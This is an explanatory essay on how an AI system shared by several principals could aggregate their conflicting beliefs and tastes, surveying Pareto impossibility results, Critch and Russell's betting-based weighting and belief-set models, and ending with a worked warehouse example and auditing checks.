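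### How it escapes Mongin's theorem, and at what cost

Mongin's theorem assumes that the merged preference has one utility function that stays the same in every state, and this agent doesn't have one. With equal weights, a whole cake for Alice adds nine times as much to the total if the cake is red as if it is green. A whole cake for Bob adds nine times as much if it is green as if it is red, so no merged belief can explain both ratios.

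*Social decision under uncertainty and responsibility for beliefs* (Hayashi and Lombardi, 2016) attributes the impossibility to this dependence on the state and credits the point to earlier work by Chambers and Hayashi.

However, the agent violates statewise dominance. Whether the cake is red or green, sharing it produces a total utility of 40 and the bet produces 30, so the robot knows in advance that the bet will produce less. These totals weight Alice's and Bob's utility equally, but sharing still produces more weighted utility in both cases if one of them counts for up to twice as much as the other.

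It makes the same choice with the winemaker's plans. It picks plan A because the owners' expected utilities sum to 115 for plan A and 104 for plan B, even though plan B has the higher merged utility in both a dry week and a wet one.

In *Aggregation of Bayesian preferences*, Federica Ceron and Vassili Vergopoulos ask whether either principle should always take priority. They compare the duel, which seems to count against the Pareto principle, with a case that seems to count against statewise dominance. A father can pay for a three-year degree for each of his two children, or for an eight-year doctorate for whichever child does better in a test. Each child thinks they have only a one-third chance of coming first, so each expects 8/3 years of study from the doctorate and prefers the three-year degree. But the doctorate provides eight years of study in total, whoever wins, while the degrees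 provide six. Statewise dominance therefore requires the father to choose the doctorate, even though both children prefer the degrees and one of them will get nothing.

Ceron and Vergopoulos therefore require the merged preference to follow a ranking only when all the principals share it and statewise dominance supports it too. With some technical assumptions, this leads to the formula

γ × (weighted average of the principals' expected utilities under their own beliefs) + (1 − γ) × (expected utility under a merged belief and a merged utility function),

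where γ is between 0 and 1. With equal weights, the father pays for both degrees if γ is above 3/4, and society forbids the duel if γ is below 20/21. A value between the two gives the answer that many people would want in both cases.

Any such value of γ also makes the robot settle the bet, which is worth 27γ + 15(1 − γ), or more than 20 whenever γ is above 5/12. If that seems wrong, lowering γ enough to prevent it would also mean giving up the degrees. The robot would need some other reason to treat the cases differently, such as a concern for equality, since the degrees leave the children equal and the bet leaves either Alice or Bob without cake.

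### How quickly a principal can lose influence

The robot in the example makes one observation, but a working AI system makes many. Suppose Alice thinks an event has an 80% chance of happening each day, Bob thinks the chance is 40%, and both think the days are independent. Each time the event happens, Alice's weight doubles relative to Bob's. If it happens ten days in a row, weights that started equal become 1,024 to 1. The agent would then take 1,000 points of utility from Bob to gain one for Alice.

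Ten in a row would be unlikely even by Alice's forecast. On a day when the event doesn't happen, the ratio shifts by a factor of three in Bob's favour, because he thought that outcome three times as likely as she did. If the event happens on eight days out of ten, as Alice would expect, the ratio ends at about 28 to 1, which would still be enough to give her every cake.

The event doesn't have to matter to either of them. Critch and Russell compare the process to a $100 bet on the year of Michael Jackson's birth, which makes a piece of trivia matter to whoever has to pay. An agent that reads the news all day would settle bets like this constantly. Each principal also has only one weight, which applies to every decision. If Nadia is the better weather forecaster, her accurate forecasts give her more say over the label on the bottle and over sales decisions, even if Tom understands the wine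 market better.

A principal who gives zero probability to something that then happens permanently loses all influence. The principals could agree on a minimum weight for each of them, but the resulting policy might not be Pareto-optimal, because it might rule out a bet that all of them wanted given their initial beliefs.

### Whether the loser will keep to the agreement

Bob accepts the bet because he expects a green cake. Once he sees a red one, he would rather share it, and the robot has nothing left to offer him. If either of them could insist on half after seeing the colour, the bet would be unenforceable and both would be back to an expected utility of 20. Critch and Russell think that settling bets openly could make contracts more attractive, but only if the principals still honour the bets after learning who won. They leave cases where principals keep some control over the running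 system for later work.

Desai and colleagues studied this problem in a simulation using a modified version of FrozenLake, a simple test environment in which an agent moves around a grid. Principal 1 wanted the agent to reach one goal and believed that its moves always worked. Principal 2 wanted it to reach a different goal and believed that each move had a 20% chance of sending it to the wrong neighbouring square.

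In one run, the moves always worked. The agent first headed for Principal 2's goal. By the ninth frame it had made eight successful moves, and it turned towards Principal 1's goal. Each successful move was 1.25 times as likely on Principal 1's beliefs as on Principal 2's, so eight of them had multiplied Principal 1's relative weight by about six. In the other run, moves could fail, and the first one did. Principal 1 had considered this impossible, so their weight fell to zero and the agent went to Principal 2's goal.

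The researchers then estimated how much reward the losing principal would have expected at each position by running 100 simulations from there, using the loser's own beliefs about how the grid worked. In the first run, Principal 2 would have stayed optimistic until the agent turned, when their expected reward fell sharply. In the other run, Principal 1 would have known after one move that the agent would never reach their goal.

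These results suggest that a losing principal may have little reason to leave until the agent visibly changes course, and a strong reason after that. But the simulation modeled principals only as utility functions and probabilities, so it doesn't show whether real people would keep their word.

Three reviewers for NIPS 2018, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, praised the idea but had doubts about its use. One wanted more experiments and pointed out that the theory covers agents that see only part of their situation, whereas the agent on the grid could see everything. Another doubted that people would insist on a Pareto-optimal policy, since they often prefer a fairer one even if it leaves possible gains unused. This reviewer also thought principals might be unwilling or unable to state their beliefs precisely enough. The third objected to the term "reinforcement learning",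 because the agent calculates its policy from models it already has and doesn't learn from rewards.

### What the principals must know about each other

The theorem assumes that the principals' initial beliefs are common knowledge, meaning that each knows what the other believes, knows that the other knows this, and so on. Critch and Russell call this assumption critical. Alice and Bob must already have heard each other's opinions and decided not to change their own any further.

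Without that assumption, the Pareto principle can lead the agent into a mistake that its principals could easily have avoided. In the card example, the two people's private information together proved the card was the joker. An agent that used each person's own belief would still bet on a suit, as both wanted, and would certainly lose.

Critch suggests that a principal who knows the other has seen something important might give up some of their weight in exchange for the information. He leaves open how to organise such a trade.

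In a 2020 interview with Daniel Filan, Critch doubted that people ever fully have common knowledge of a disagreement. He imagined two people debating whether people should have privacy from AI systems. They trace their dispute to a prediction about whether people will end up distressed, and are satisfied with that. But they may never have checked whether they mean the same thing by "distressed". In his experience, talking longer always uncovers some confusion, miscommunication or difference in information. If he is right, some of the bets the agent settles would come from misunderstandings.

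The agent also relies on the beliefs its principals report, and a principal can sometimes gain by lying. The third NIPS reviewer thought that the method removed the incentive to cheat, because principals gain influence when their reported beliefs predict events well. But suppose that in the cake example Alice tells the robot that red has a 50% chance, while Bob honestly says 10%. If the cake is red, the weights move five to one in her favour and she still gets all of it. If it is green, they move only nine to five in Bob's favour, so the robot shares it. By her true beliefs, Alice now expects 29 instead of 27. Bob expects 18, which is less than he would get from always sharing. If both claim to be undecided, the robot shares the cake whatever its colour, so they lose the bet that both wanted. Critch lists honest reporting among the unsolved problems.

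### Why Critch proposed it, and later work

Critch's main motive was to prevent an arms race. If two nations can't agree on what a jointly owned AI system should do, each may build its own and rush to finish first, leaving less time to make it safe. A bet that each side expects to win makes a shared system more attractive to both, so they are more likely to accept it. Critch and Russell apply the same reasoning to office software that a team controls together and to household robots that serve a family.

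But Critch doesn't claim that an agent ought to behave this way. He told Filan that the result is "not normative" and that it reveals a conflict between cooperation and fairness. People with false beliefs may join because of those beliefs, then lose more and more control as the agent learns. When Filan asked how the paper might make the world worse, Critch imagined someone just running the formula, and people signing up to something that looked good to all of them but badly harmed those who were wrong, though he thought this unlikely. He wanted principals to share information first, so they would start on more equal terms.

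He also said that the idea had attracted scattered interest but no sustained follow-up. Much of the later work on AI systems that serve several people is about conflicting preferences. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) studies robots that learn from several humans who want different things and may misrepresent what they want. Halpern (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, surveys ways to combine conflicting human judgements when training language models. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites Critch and Russell for the point that Harsanyi's theorem needs common beliefs, but it objects to aggregating preferences on practical, political and foundational grounds.

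Another approach is to give each principal a separate agent and manage conflicts between the agents. *MPAC* (2026) proposes a protocol in which disagreements are settled by mutual agreement, by an arbitration policy the principals chose in advance, or by an arbiter they all accept. No single agent then has to combine everyone's beliefs and tastes, although an arbiter may face the same problem.

Some later papers do address differences in belief. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) notes that an AI system and a human with the same tastes can make different decisions because they expect different things to happen. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) warns that aggregating preferences with different subjective probabilities can leave the group worse off when the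 agent is better informed than its principals. It recommends trying to bring the principals' probabilities together.

That problem would affect the vineyard if Nadia put the chance of a dry week at 30% and Tom put it at 20%, while the system's satellite data implied 90%. The system can update both owners' forecasts on the data, but only according to what each owner thinks such data mean. If neither trusts satellites, the forecasts stay low and the system has to pick the grapes.

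*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) discusses letting principals share information privately with the AI system and not with one another. They would have to trust the system to use the information well without revealing it. ARCHES also describes a possible side effect of systems that find plans acceptable to people who disagree. People who no longer have to settle their disagreements to get things done have less reason to find out who is right, so their beliefs may become less accurate over time.

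## Working with a set of beliefs instead of one

So far, Nadia and Tom have each had one exact forecast, but few people could justify putting the chance of a dry week at 60% rather than 57%. Nadia might say only that it is between 30% and 70%. Perhaps the impossibility comes from demanding too much precision, and a system that used a range of forecasts could respect both owners.

A person's *belief set* contains every probability function she considers plausible. If the only possible states are a dry week and a wet one, the set is a range of probabilities for a dry week.

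### Two ways to choose with a range

In a model by the economist Truman Bewley, a person prefers one option to another only if it has the higher expected utility under every belief in her set. If Nadia's range is 0.5 to 0.7, waiting is worth between 50 and 70 to her, so she prefers it to picking now, which is worth 40. If her range is 0.3 to 0.7, waiting is worth between 30 and 70, and she has no preference. She isn't indifferent, because a tiny bonus for picking now would lead an indifferent person to pick but would still leave Nadia unable to compare the two options.

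*Maximin expected utility*, a model by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, values each option by its expected utility under the worst belief in the set. With a range of 0.3 to 0.7, Nadia values waiting at 30, so she picks. The model ranks every pair of options, but it gives hedges extra value. An option that yields a great vintage only if the week is dry is worth 30 to her, and so is one that yields a great vintage only if the week is wet. A coin toss between the two gives her a 50% chance of a great vintage whatever the weather, so it is worth 50. Someone who maximises ordinary expected utility never values a coin toss between two options more than both of them.

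### When the full Pareto principle works

Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Social Decisions*, gave Bewley preferences to the principals and to the agent. They also assumed, like Mongin, that for each principal there are two outcomes between which only that principal has a preference. They proved that the full Pareto principle then holds exactly when two conditions are met:

- The merged utility function is a weighted sum of the principals' utility functions, with no negative weights.
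- Every belief in the merged set also belongs to the belief set of each principal with a positive weight.

In one example, the French government puts the chance of severe global warming under some policy at 10% to 50%, and the British government puts it at 40% to 60%. If the European Commission wants to respect both, it can only use chances between 40% and 50%.

A shared belief is enough because if both governments prefer a policy under every belief they consider plausible, they both prefer it under the beliefs they share. Under those beliefs, the policy also ranks higher on any weighted sum of their utilities. Their agreement passes the no-betting test too, since the shared beliefs support it for everyone. The winemaker's plan A fails that test, so if Nadia's and Tom's ranges overlap, they can't both prefer plan A under every belief in their ranges.

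If the principals' ranges of belief don't overlap, at least one principal gets no weight. Nadia and Tom's exact forecasts of 0.9 and 0.2 are the extreme case, because each range is a single point. Giving the system a range of its own doesn't help unless the principals themselves are unsure. Danan and colleagues showed that if all the principals have exact beliefs, the full Pareto principle requires the merged preference to have an exact belief too.

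Even then, the most confident principal has the most influence. If Nadia's range is 0.3 to 0.7 and Tom insists on exactly 0.5, a system that gives both of them weight must use 0.5. An owner can therefore gain influence by reporting a narrower range than she really holds, and if both owners do this, their ranges may no longer overlap.

When principals share no belief that they all find plausible, Danan and colleagues instead use the common-taste Pareto principle, which applies only to options whose outcomes everyone ranks by the same tastes. The merged utility function is again a weighted sum, and each belief in the merged set must be a weighted average of beliefs that the principals find plausible. The Commission could then use any chances from 10% to 60%. It could still do so if the French range shrank to between 10% and 30%, even though this would include chances such as 35%, which neither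 government would consider plausible.

### A cautious agent with confident principals

Alon and Gayer (2016), in *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors*, studied principals who each have one exact belief and an agent that uses maximin because they disagree. They imposed two conditions, which Li (2022), in *Preference Aggregation with a Robust Pareto Criterion*, restates:

- **Lottery Pareto.** This resembles the restricted Pareto rule, but it covers shared preferences instead of shared indifference.
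- **Likelihood Pareto.** If everyone thinks one event at least as likely as another, the agent is at least as willing to bet on it.

These conditions hold exactly when the merged utility function is a weighted sum of the principals' utility functions and the merged set contains only weighted averages of their beliefs. If two principals forecast probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the system could use the whole range between them, a narrower range such as 0.4 to 0.7, or just 0.55. As Alon and Gayer put it, the system adds no uncertainty beyond the principals' disagreement.

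It takes a third condition to make the agent use the whole range. Suppose everyone agrees that a wheel wins 30% of the time. Tom thinks the chance of a dry week is below 30%, while Nadia thinks it is 90%. Under the third condition, Tom's opinion alone forces the agent to bet on the wheel rather than on a dry week.

Li gets the same result from a single condition. The agent must prefer option A to option B if, under some reasonable belief, B is worse for everyone than A is under any reasonable belief. For example, picking now gives Nadia 40 and Tom 70 whatever the forecast, while waiting gives each of them 20 at a forecast of 0.2. The system must therefore prefer picking, whatever weights it gives Nadia and Tom.

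### When the principals are cautious too

Maximin causes more trouble when the principals use it themselves. Suppose Nadia and Tom still have to name their wine, and both think the chance of a dry week could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. Each again values their own family's name at 100, the other family's at 0, and a plain label at 30. Someone suggests using Nadia's family name if the week is dry and Tom's if it is wet.

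Nadia's worst belief gives a dry week a 20% chance, and Tom's gives a wet week a 20% chance, so each values this suggestion at 20 and prefers the plain label. But with equal weights, the suggestion is worth 50 to the system in either kind of week, and the plain label is worth 30. As with the winemaker's plans, the system must either overrule both owners or violate statewise dominance. Changing the weights removes the problem only if one owner gets all the weight.

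Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud (2007), in *Representation and aggregation of preferences under uncertainty*, proved a general version of this result. In a broad class of models that includes maximin, anyone who isn't neutral towards uncertainty either is a dictator or gets no weight. This remains true if utilities vary with the state. It also holds when everyone has the same belief set, so limiting the Pareto principle to people with the same beliefs doesn't avoid it.

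*Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle* (Zuber 2015) covers a wider class of preferences, those that rank every pair of options, satisfy statewise dominance and treat known odds in the usual way. When tastes are as varied as Mongin required, strong Pareto is possible only if all the principals maximise expected utility and share a single exact belief.

The problem can remain even when principals agree on what the evidence leaves open. Hayashi (2021), in *Collective decision under ignorance*, assumes that everybody knows the true probabilities lie in some objective set but knows nothing about which member is true or more likely to be true. The Pareto principle then leads to dictatorship, both under maximin and under a rule that averages an option's worst and best expected utilities. Hayashi concludes that we must either weaken the Pareto principle or stop requiring this kind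 of caution from the agent, and shows that either change makes a merger possible.

### When some beliefs are more plausible than others

Bewley's model treats every belief in the set alike. If Nadia's range is 0.4 to 0.8, she may still find 0.6 more plausible than 0.8. Kensei Nakamura's *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* allows for this by using *variational Bewley preferences*, a model due to José Heleno Faro. A person with such preferences considers option *f* at least as good as option *g* if, for every belief *p*,

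Eₚ[u(f)] + c(p) ≥ Eₚ[u(g)].

The number c(p) is zero for the beliefs she finds most plausible and larger for less plausible ones. If c(p) is 10, option *f* can be up to 10 points worse than *g* under that belief before she objects. Bewley's model is the special case in which c(p) is zero inside the set and infinite outside it.

Nakamura again assumes that each principal has a pair of outcomes that matters only to them. The full Pareto principle then implies that the merged utility function is a weighted sum, and that

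c₀(p) ≥ aᵢcᵢ(p)

for every belief *p* and every principal *i*, where aᵢ is the principal's weight. To see why, take two options that differ only in ways that Nadia cares about. Everyone else is indifferent, so if she accepts one over the other, the system must too. It therefore can't be quicker to object than she is, once we allow for her weight.

Suppose Nadia finds 0.6 the most plausible chance of a dry week and Tom finds 0.5 the most plausible. At every belief, c(p) is above zero for at least one of them. If both have positive weight, c₀(p) must be above zero everywhere, but in this model it must be zero somewhere, so one of them must have no weight. The same would be true if Tom's most plausible chance were 0.599. In general, the principals can all have positive weight only if they all find some belief *most* plausible in common.

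This makes the earlier way around the impossibility look fragile. If Nadia's forecasts range from 0.4 to 0.8 and Tom's from 0.3 to 0.7, a system can respect both people as long as it treats every forecast in each range as equally plausible. Once it also records which forecasts they favour, it may have to ignore either Nadia or Tom. Nakamura notes that a similar condition determines whether people with such graded beliefs can reach an efficient arrangement without betting against each other.

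These preferences can also violate transitivity. If c(p) is 10, the agent may accept a change that loses 8 points under belief *p*, then accept another that loses 8 more, yet object to making both changes at once. If we require transitivity, we return to Bewley's model, and the agent's belief set can then contain only beliefs that everyone with positive weight finds most plausible.

Nakamura leaves open whether some reasonable restriction of the Pareto principle would avoid the impossibility. The common-taste restriction doesn't work well here because c(p) is measured in units of utility. If we rescale a person's utilities, we have to rescale c(p) too, so we can't merge the beliefs separately from the tastes.

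### Agreeing not to judge

*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, by Leo Kurata and Nakamura, returns to Bewley's model to study how an agent should treat people who can't decide. The ordinary Pareto principle ignores them, but someone who declines to endorse an option usually has a reason. Kurata and Nakamura therefore consider a second principle, *Pareto\**, under which the agent must not judge X to be at least as good as Y if no principal does.

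In the paper's example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, compare a reform with the status quo. The status quo is worth 0 to both. The reform gives Ann 30 in state A and −70 in state B, and it gives Bob the reverse. Both consider any probability of state A from 0.2 to 0.8 plausible.

| Chance of state A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reform's expected utility for Ann | −50 | −20 | 10 |
| Reform's expected utility for Bob | 10 | −20 | −50 |
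| Average | −20 | −20 | −20 |

Ann can't say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, because the reform would be better for her if state A had a chance above 0.7. Neither can Bob, because the reform would be better for him if that chance were below 0.3. Under Pareto\*, the agent therefore must not judge the status quo at least as good, even though with equal weights it is 20 points better in both states.

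This is spurious unanimity again, although Ann and Bob have the same belief set. Ann holds back because of beliefs near 0.8, and Bob because of beliefs near 0.2. The ordinary Pareto principle requires nothing here, since neither prefers one policy to the other under every belief in the set.

Kurata and Nakamura proved that when tastes are as varied as in the other theorems, Pareto\* holds only if everyone with positive weight shares a single exact belief or one person's taste is the merged taste. So a shared belief set is not enough for Pareto\*, though it is enough for the ordinary principle.

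They then limited Pareto\* to options whose outcomes everyone values in the same way. Suppose the reform gives both politicians 30 in state A and −70 in state B, so each wants it only if the chance of state A is at least 0.7. Ann's range is now 0.6 to 0.8 and Bob's is 0.2 to 0.3. Neither can endorse the reform, because Ann's range extends below 0.7 and Bob's lies entirely below it. The common-taste rule of Danan and colleagues would still let the agent adopt 0.8 as its only belief and endorse the reform.

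The restricted version of Pareto\* prevents this. It holds exactly when two conditions are met. The merged utility function must be a weighted sum with no negative weights, and whenever we take one plausible belief from each principal, the merged set must contain some weighted average of them. If we take 0.6 from Ann and 0.3 from Bob, for example, the set must contain a probability from 0.3 to 0.6. This condition on beliefs limits what the agent may leave out of its set, while the one from Danan and colleagues limits what it may include. An agent can always satisfy both belief conditions. If all the principals have the same belief set, the two together require the agent to adopt that set.

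Oddly, the restricted principle can rule out a single belief when the principals have the same range. With Ann's and Bob's separate ranges, any single belief from 0.3 to 0.6 satisfies the principle. If both have the range 0.2 to 0.8, no single belief does, because the merged set must contain every belief they share, so the agent must keep more uncertainty when they have more in common.

### The price for an agent that has to act

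Suppose the vineyard's system weights the owners equally and considers every chance of a dry week between their forecasts of 20% and 90%. Waiting is worth between 20 and 90, picking is worth 55, and selling to the merchant is worth 27.5. In Bewley's model, the system can rule out selling because picking is better under every belief. But it can't rank waiting against picking, since waiting is better only if the chance of a dry week is above 55%. *Robust Social Planning* (Mudekereza, 2025) points out the same limitation in the belief-neutral test of Brunnermeier and colleagues.

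The grapes keep ripening while the system is undecided. If it departs from the default only when a change is better under every belief, it leaves them on the vine. If the owners had already booked pickers for the morning, the same system would let the picking go ahead. Whoever sets the default therefore decides whether the grapes are picked, without having to persuade anyone about the weather or the wine.

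Ignoring the default can be worse. A system that moves freely between options it can't rank might switch from waiting to picking, then accept a 5-point penalty to switch back. It can make both switches because it can't rank the options at either step, but it ends up with its original plan and 5 fewer points.

Danan and colleagues describe how an agent can turn an incomplete ranking into a complete one. It gives each option the value

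α × (worst expected utility) + (1 − α) × (best expected utility),

where α is a number from 0 to 1 that measures caution and may differ from option to option. For waiting, this comes to 90 − 70α, so the system waits if α is below one half and picks if it is above. They see a wide belief set as giving the decision maker flexibility. For Nadia and Tom, this flexibility means that the system's α decides what happens to their crop. An α of one half gives waiting the same value as a forecast of 55%, so choosing α here is much like choosing the merged belief that the set was supposed to make unnecessary.

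Maximin sets α to 1, which lets the most pessimistic principal decide how much a risky option is worth. If eight more owners joined who all shared Nadia's forecast of 90%, the system would still value waiting at 20. Tom could lower that value to 0 by claiming to be certain of rain, and nobody could raise it by exaggerating in the other direction.

Li, like Alon and Gayer, defends caution for important decisions, especially irreversible ones. A decision maker may also have reason to be more cautious than any of the experts advising it. Yang discusses an option that gains 1 in two states and loses 2 in a third. A decision maker who doubts the experts' overall competence may refuse this option even though they all favour it. But an agent that makes the same kind of choice every autumn would miss many great vintages if it always planned for the worst forecast.

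A belief set may be more useful for deciding when to ask than for deciding what to do. If the system can't rank waiting against picking, it can tell Nadia and Tom that the answer depends on whether the chance of a dry week is above 55%. To settle that, they only need to agree on which side of 55% the chance falls, even if their exact forecasts differ.

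## One decision worked under each rule

Different rules can select different options even when applied to the same beliefs and tastes. In the invented numerical example below, three of the rules each select a different option.

Two firms, A and B, own a warehouse and share an AI system that plans how to use it. In state 1, demand for storage grows over the coming year, and in state 2 it shrinks. A puts the chance of growth at 0.9, and B puts it at 0.2. The system has four options:

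- Q leaves the warehouse as it is.
- R is a wager on demand. A wins if demand grows and B wins if it shrinks, but the loser loses more than the winner gains because the contract is costly to enforce.
- C is a small extension. A takes the risk, and B earns a little either way.
- D is a large extension, which helps both firms if demand grows and hurts both if it shrinks.

Each firm's utility is zero at the status quo, and the two firms have already agreed to give a point of utility the same weight whichever firm gains it.

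| | Q | R | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1: utility for A, B | 0, 0 | 2, −3 | 2, 1 | 3, 2.5 |
| State 2: utility for A, B | 0, 0 | −3, 2 | −1, 0.5 | −2, −2 |
| Total in state 1 | 0 | −1 | 3 | 5.5 |
| Total in state 2 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | −4 |

An agent that uses each firm's own beliefs adds up what the firms expect, while an agent with a merged belief applies one forecast to the totals. As in the vineyard example, linear pooling gives a forecast of 0.55 and geometric pooling gives 0.6.

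| | Q | R | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's expected utility at 0.9 | 0 | 0.9×2 − 0.1×3 = 1.5 | 0.9×2 − 0.1×1 = 1.7 | 0.9×3 − 0.1×2 = 2.5 |
| B's expected utility at 0.2 | 0 | 0.8×2 − 0.2×3 = 1 | 0.2×1 + 0.8×0.5 = 0.6 | 0.2×2.5 − 0.8×2 = −1.1 |
| Own beliefs (sum) | 0 | **2.5** | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Linear pooling (0.55) | 0 | −1 | 0.55×3 − 0.45×0.5 = **1.425** | 0.55×5.5 − 0.45×4 = 1.225 |
| Geometric pooling (0.6) | 0 | −1 | 0.6×3 − 0.4×0.5 = 1.6 | 0.6×5.5 − 0.4×4 = **1.7** |

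The own-beliefs rule chooses R, linear pooling chooses C and geometric pooling chooses D. R is B's favourite option and D is A's, so the first and third rules choose what one firm would have chosen as dictator, although they treat the firms equally. C is each firm's second choice. D is the only one of the three that either firm considers worse than doing nothing.

The no-betting test compares each option with the status quo. Both firms prefer R to Q, but R fails because no single forecast would lead both to prefer it. A prefers R only if the chance of growth is above 0.6, and B only if it is below 0.4. C passes because B gains from it in both states and A wants it at any forecast above 1/3, but it fails the stricter unanimity test because A would refuse it at B's forecast of 0.2. The test doesn't apply to D because B doesn't want it at its actual forecast, although both firms would want it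 if they shared a forecast above 0.44.

If the system instead allows every forecast from 0.2 to 0.9, C is worth between 0.2 and 2.65, and D between −2.1 and 4.55. Only C beats Q throughout the range, and the system can't rank C against D. Danan and colleagues find options that remain open by taking each forecast strictly inside the range and checking which option is best under it. Here that gives C for the lower forecasts and D for the higher ones. Brunnermeier and colleagues advise a planner to leave the market alone when their criterion identifies no option as efficient or inefficient. A regulator can do that, but the warehouse system has to choose between C and D. The maximin rule would choose C, because its worst case is the best of the four.

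### How far the numbers can move

With equal utility weights, any agent with a single forecast chooses Q if the chance of growth is below 1/7, C if it is between 1/7 and 0.583, and D if it is above 0.583. It never chooses R. The two pooling rules disagree because their forecasts, 0.55 and 0.6, fall on either side of 0.583.

The disagreement between the rules doesn't depend much on how the system weights the firms' utilities. Linear pooling ranks C above D unless A's utility weight is more than three times B's. Geometric pooling ranks D above C unless A's weight is less than half of B's. The own-beliefs rule chooses R when A's weight is less than twice B's, C when it is between 2 and 2.125 times B's, and D when it is higher.

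The weights on the firms' forecasts affect the decision much more than the utility weights do. If A's forecast gets more than 55% of the weight, linear pooling chooses D as well. If A's forecast gets less than 48%, geometric pooling chooses C. The forecast weights therefore need more negotiation than the utility weights, rather than a default of 50%.

Either firm could also change the outcome by misreporting. Under linear pooling, A can get D by reporting 0.97 instead of 0.9. Under geometric pooling, B can block D by reporting 0.17 instead of 0.2. Extreme reports affect geometric pooling more, and *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) describes it as sensitive to probabilities near zero. If B reported 0.02, the linear forecast would fall to 0.46 and the geometric one to 0.3.

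A designer can run calculations like these before releasing a system, and an auditor can run them on its decisions afterwards. Four checks are especially useful.

### Does an agreed option lose in total in every state?

The first check adds up the firms' gains and losses from the agreed option, R, in each state. The total is a loss of one point whether demand grows or shrinks. By the theorem of Gilboa and colleagues, no shared belief can support such an agreement, which indicates that the firms agree only because their forecasts conflict.

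An option can fail the no-betting test even if it doesn't lose in every state at the weights the system uses. If A's utility counted double, for example, R would gain 1 point in state 1 and lose 4 in state 2, but both firms still wouldn't want it under any shared forecast. The auditor should therefore try several weightings, or look directly for a forecast under which both firms want the option.

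Brunnermeier and colleagues faced the same difficulty with the pillow bet, since a planner who cares mostly about one of the bettors may approve of it. They looked for a transfer that does better than the bet. In the published version of the example, one bettor expects to win $80 on average from the other and expects the pillow to be ruined. By his forecast, both would do better if the other man gave him $80 and they kept the pillow. The same approach works for R if the firms can transfer utility one for one. By A's forecast, R is worth 1.5 to A and −2.5 to B, so a transfer of 2 from B to A would be better for both.

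Agreements like R also give outsiders a way to make money. Gilboa and colleagues showed that someone who knows the parties' utilities, and sees that they want a deal that fails the test, can design a bet they will accept from any riskless starting position. An outsider who sees both firms accept R knows that A's forecast is above 0.6 and B's is below 0.4. The outsider could then offer a contract that moves one point from B to A if demand grows and one point from A to B if it shrinks, and charge each firm 0.1. Both firms would expect to gain, so an agent using their own beliefs would sign, and the outsider would collect 0.2 either way.

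An agent that uses its principals' own beliefs will produce this sign even when it works as designed. In that case, the auditor should find out whether the firms knew they were betting against each other. If a system that is supposed to use a merged belief chooses R, its calculations are wrong or its utility weights are not what its designers intended.

### Does the choice turn on the pooling rule?

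If every plausible pooling rule leads to the same option, nobody has to settle which rule is right. In the warehouse case the rules lead to different options, so the auditor has to find out how the firms arrived at their forecasts.

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, worked out when each of several rules gives the correct probability. They then simulated situations in which they controlled how two reports arose, and confirmed that each rule was right when its assumptions held. Applied to the warehouse, their results give these conditions:

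- Averaging is correct if exactly one of the two forecasts applies to the case at hand and each is equally likely to be the one. For example, A's forecast might hold if a new motorway opens and B's if it doesn't.
- Multiplying the odds is correct if both firms are well calibrated, started from a 50% chance of growth and have independent evidence. A's odds of 9 to 1 and B's odds of 1 to 4 then become 9 to 4, or 69%.
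- Geometric pooling is correct in several situations. One is the same as for multiplying odds, except that both firms exaggerate, so that each reports the square of the odds its evidence supports.

The system should choose C in the first situation and D in the other two. If the firms started from a shared forecast other than 50%, multiplying their odds counts that forecast twice, so the result needs a correction. If both started at 70%, for example, the corrected chance of growth is only 49%, and C is the better choice.

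An accuracy test that only scores whether the system predicted the right state could miss all this. Tammet and colleagues point out that different rules can give quite different probabilities that still fall on the same side of one half. For reports of 0.3 and 0.8, averaging gives 0.55, geometric pooling gives 0.57 and multiplying the odds gives 0.63. All three rules also predict growth for the warehouse, so they would get the same score. The auditor should test forecasts at the threshold where the decision changes, which is 0.583 for the warehouse.

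### Would shared evidence dissolve the agreement?

Suppose both firms started with a 50% probability of growth. A has seen new orders that are nine times as likely before growth as before a decline, and B has seen cancellations that are four times as likely before a decline as before growth. If the two observations are independent given what demand will do, both firms should move to 69% once they share them.

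| Expected utility at 69% | Q | R | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.46 | 1.08 | 1.46 |
| B | 0 | −1.46 | 0.85 | 1.12 |

B no longer wants R, and both firms now like D best. Exchanging sales figures would have helped them more than any choice of formula, because all three rules also choose D once the firms' beliefs agree.

Sharing information doesn't always favour the bolder option. B may already know about A's orders and know that the customer who placed them has gone bankrupt. If learning this lowers A's forecast to 20%, A will prefer Q to everything else, so the agreements on R and C both disappear. The agreement on R would disappear at any shared forecast, but the agreement on C survives if the shared forecast is above 1/3.

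If the principals would stop agreeing once they shared what they know, they agree only because each of them is missing something, and the system should wait if it can. Sometimes an auditor can tell this from the beliefs alone. Pivato and Tchouante note that the states each person has ruled out can reveal private information, and that a planner who knows enough about people's beliefs to apply the restricted Pareto rule already knows enough to combine that information. That would work in the card example, where each person has ruled out one colour. In the warehouse example, neither firm has ruled out growth or decline, so the auditor has to ask the firms for their evidence.

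The firms may also exchange everything they know and still disagree. The theorem of Critch and Russell applies to any such disagreement that the agent can't mediate. If A and B still want R after this exchange, they are knowingly making a bet, and the case for letting them is much stronger.

### Whose weight moves as evidence arrives?

Suppose the firms face the same four options every year and treat the years as independent. In the first year, an agent using each firm's own beliefs chooses R, demand grows, and B loses 3 points. Because A gave growth a probability of 0.9 and B gave it 0.2, A's utility now counts 4.5 times as much as B's. The next year the agent chooses D, which scores 4.5 × 2.5 − 1.1 = 10.15, against 8.25 for C and 7.75 for R, although B still expects D to do more harm than good. If demand had shrunk instead, B's utility would count eight times as much as A's, and the agent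 would choose R again.

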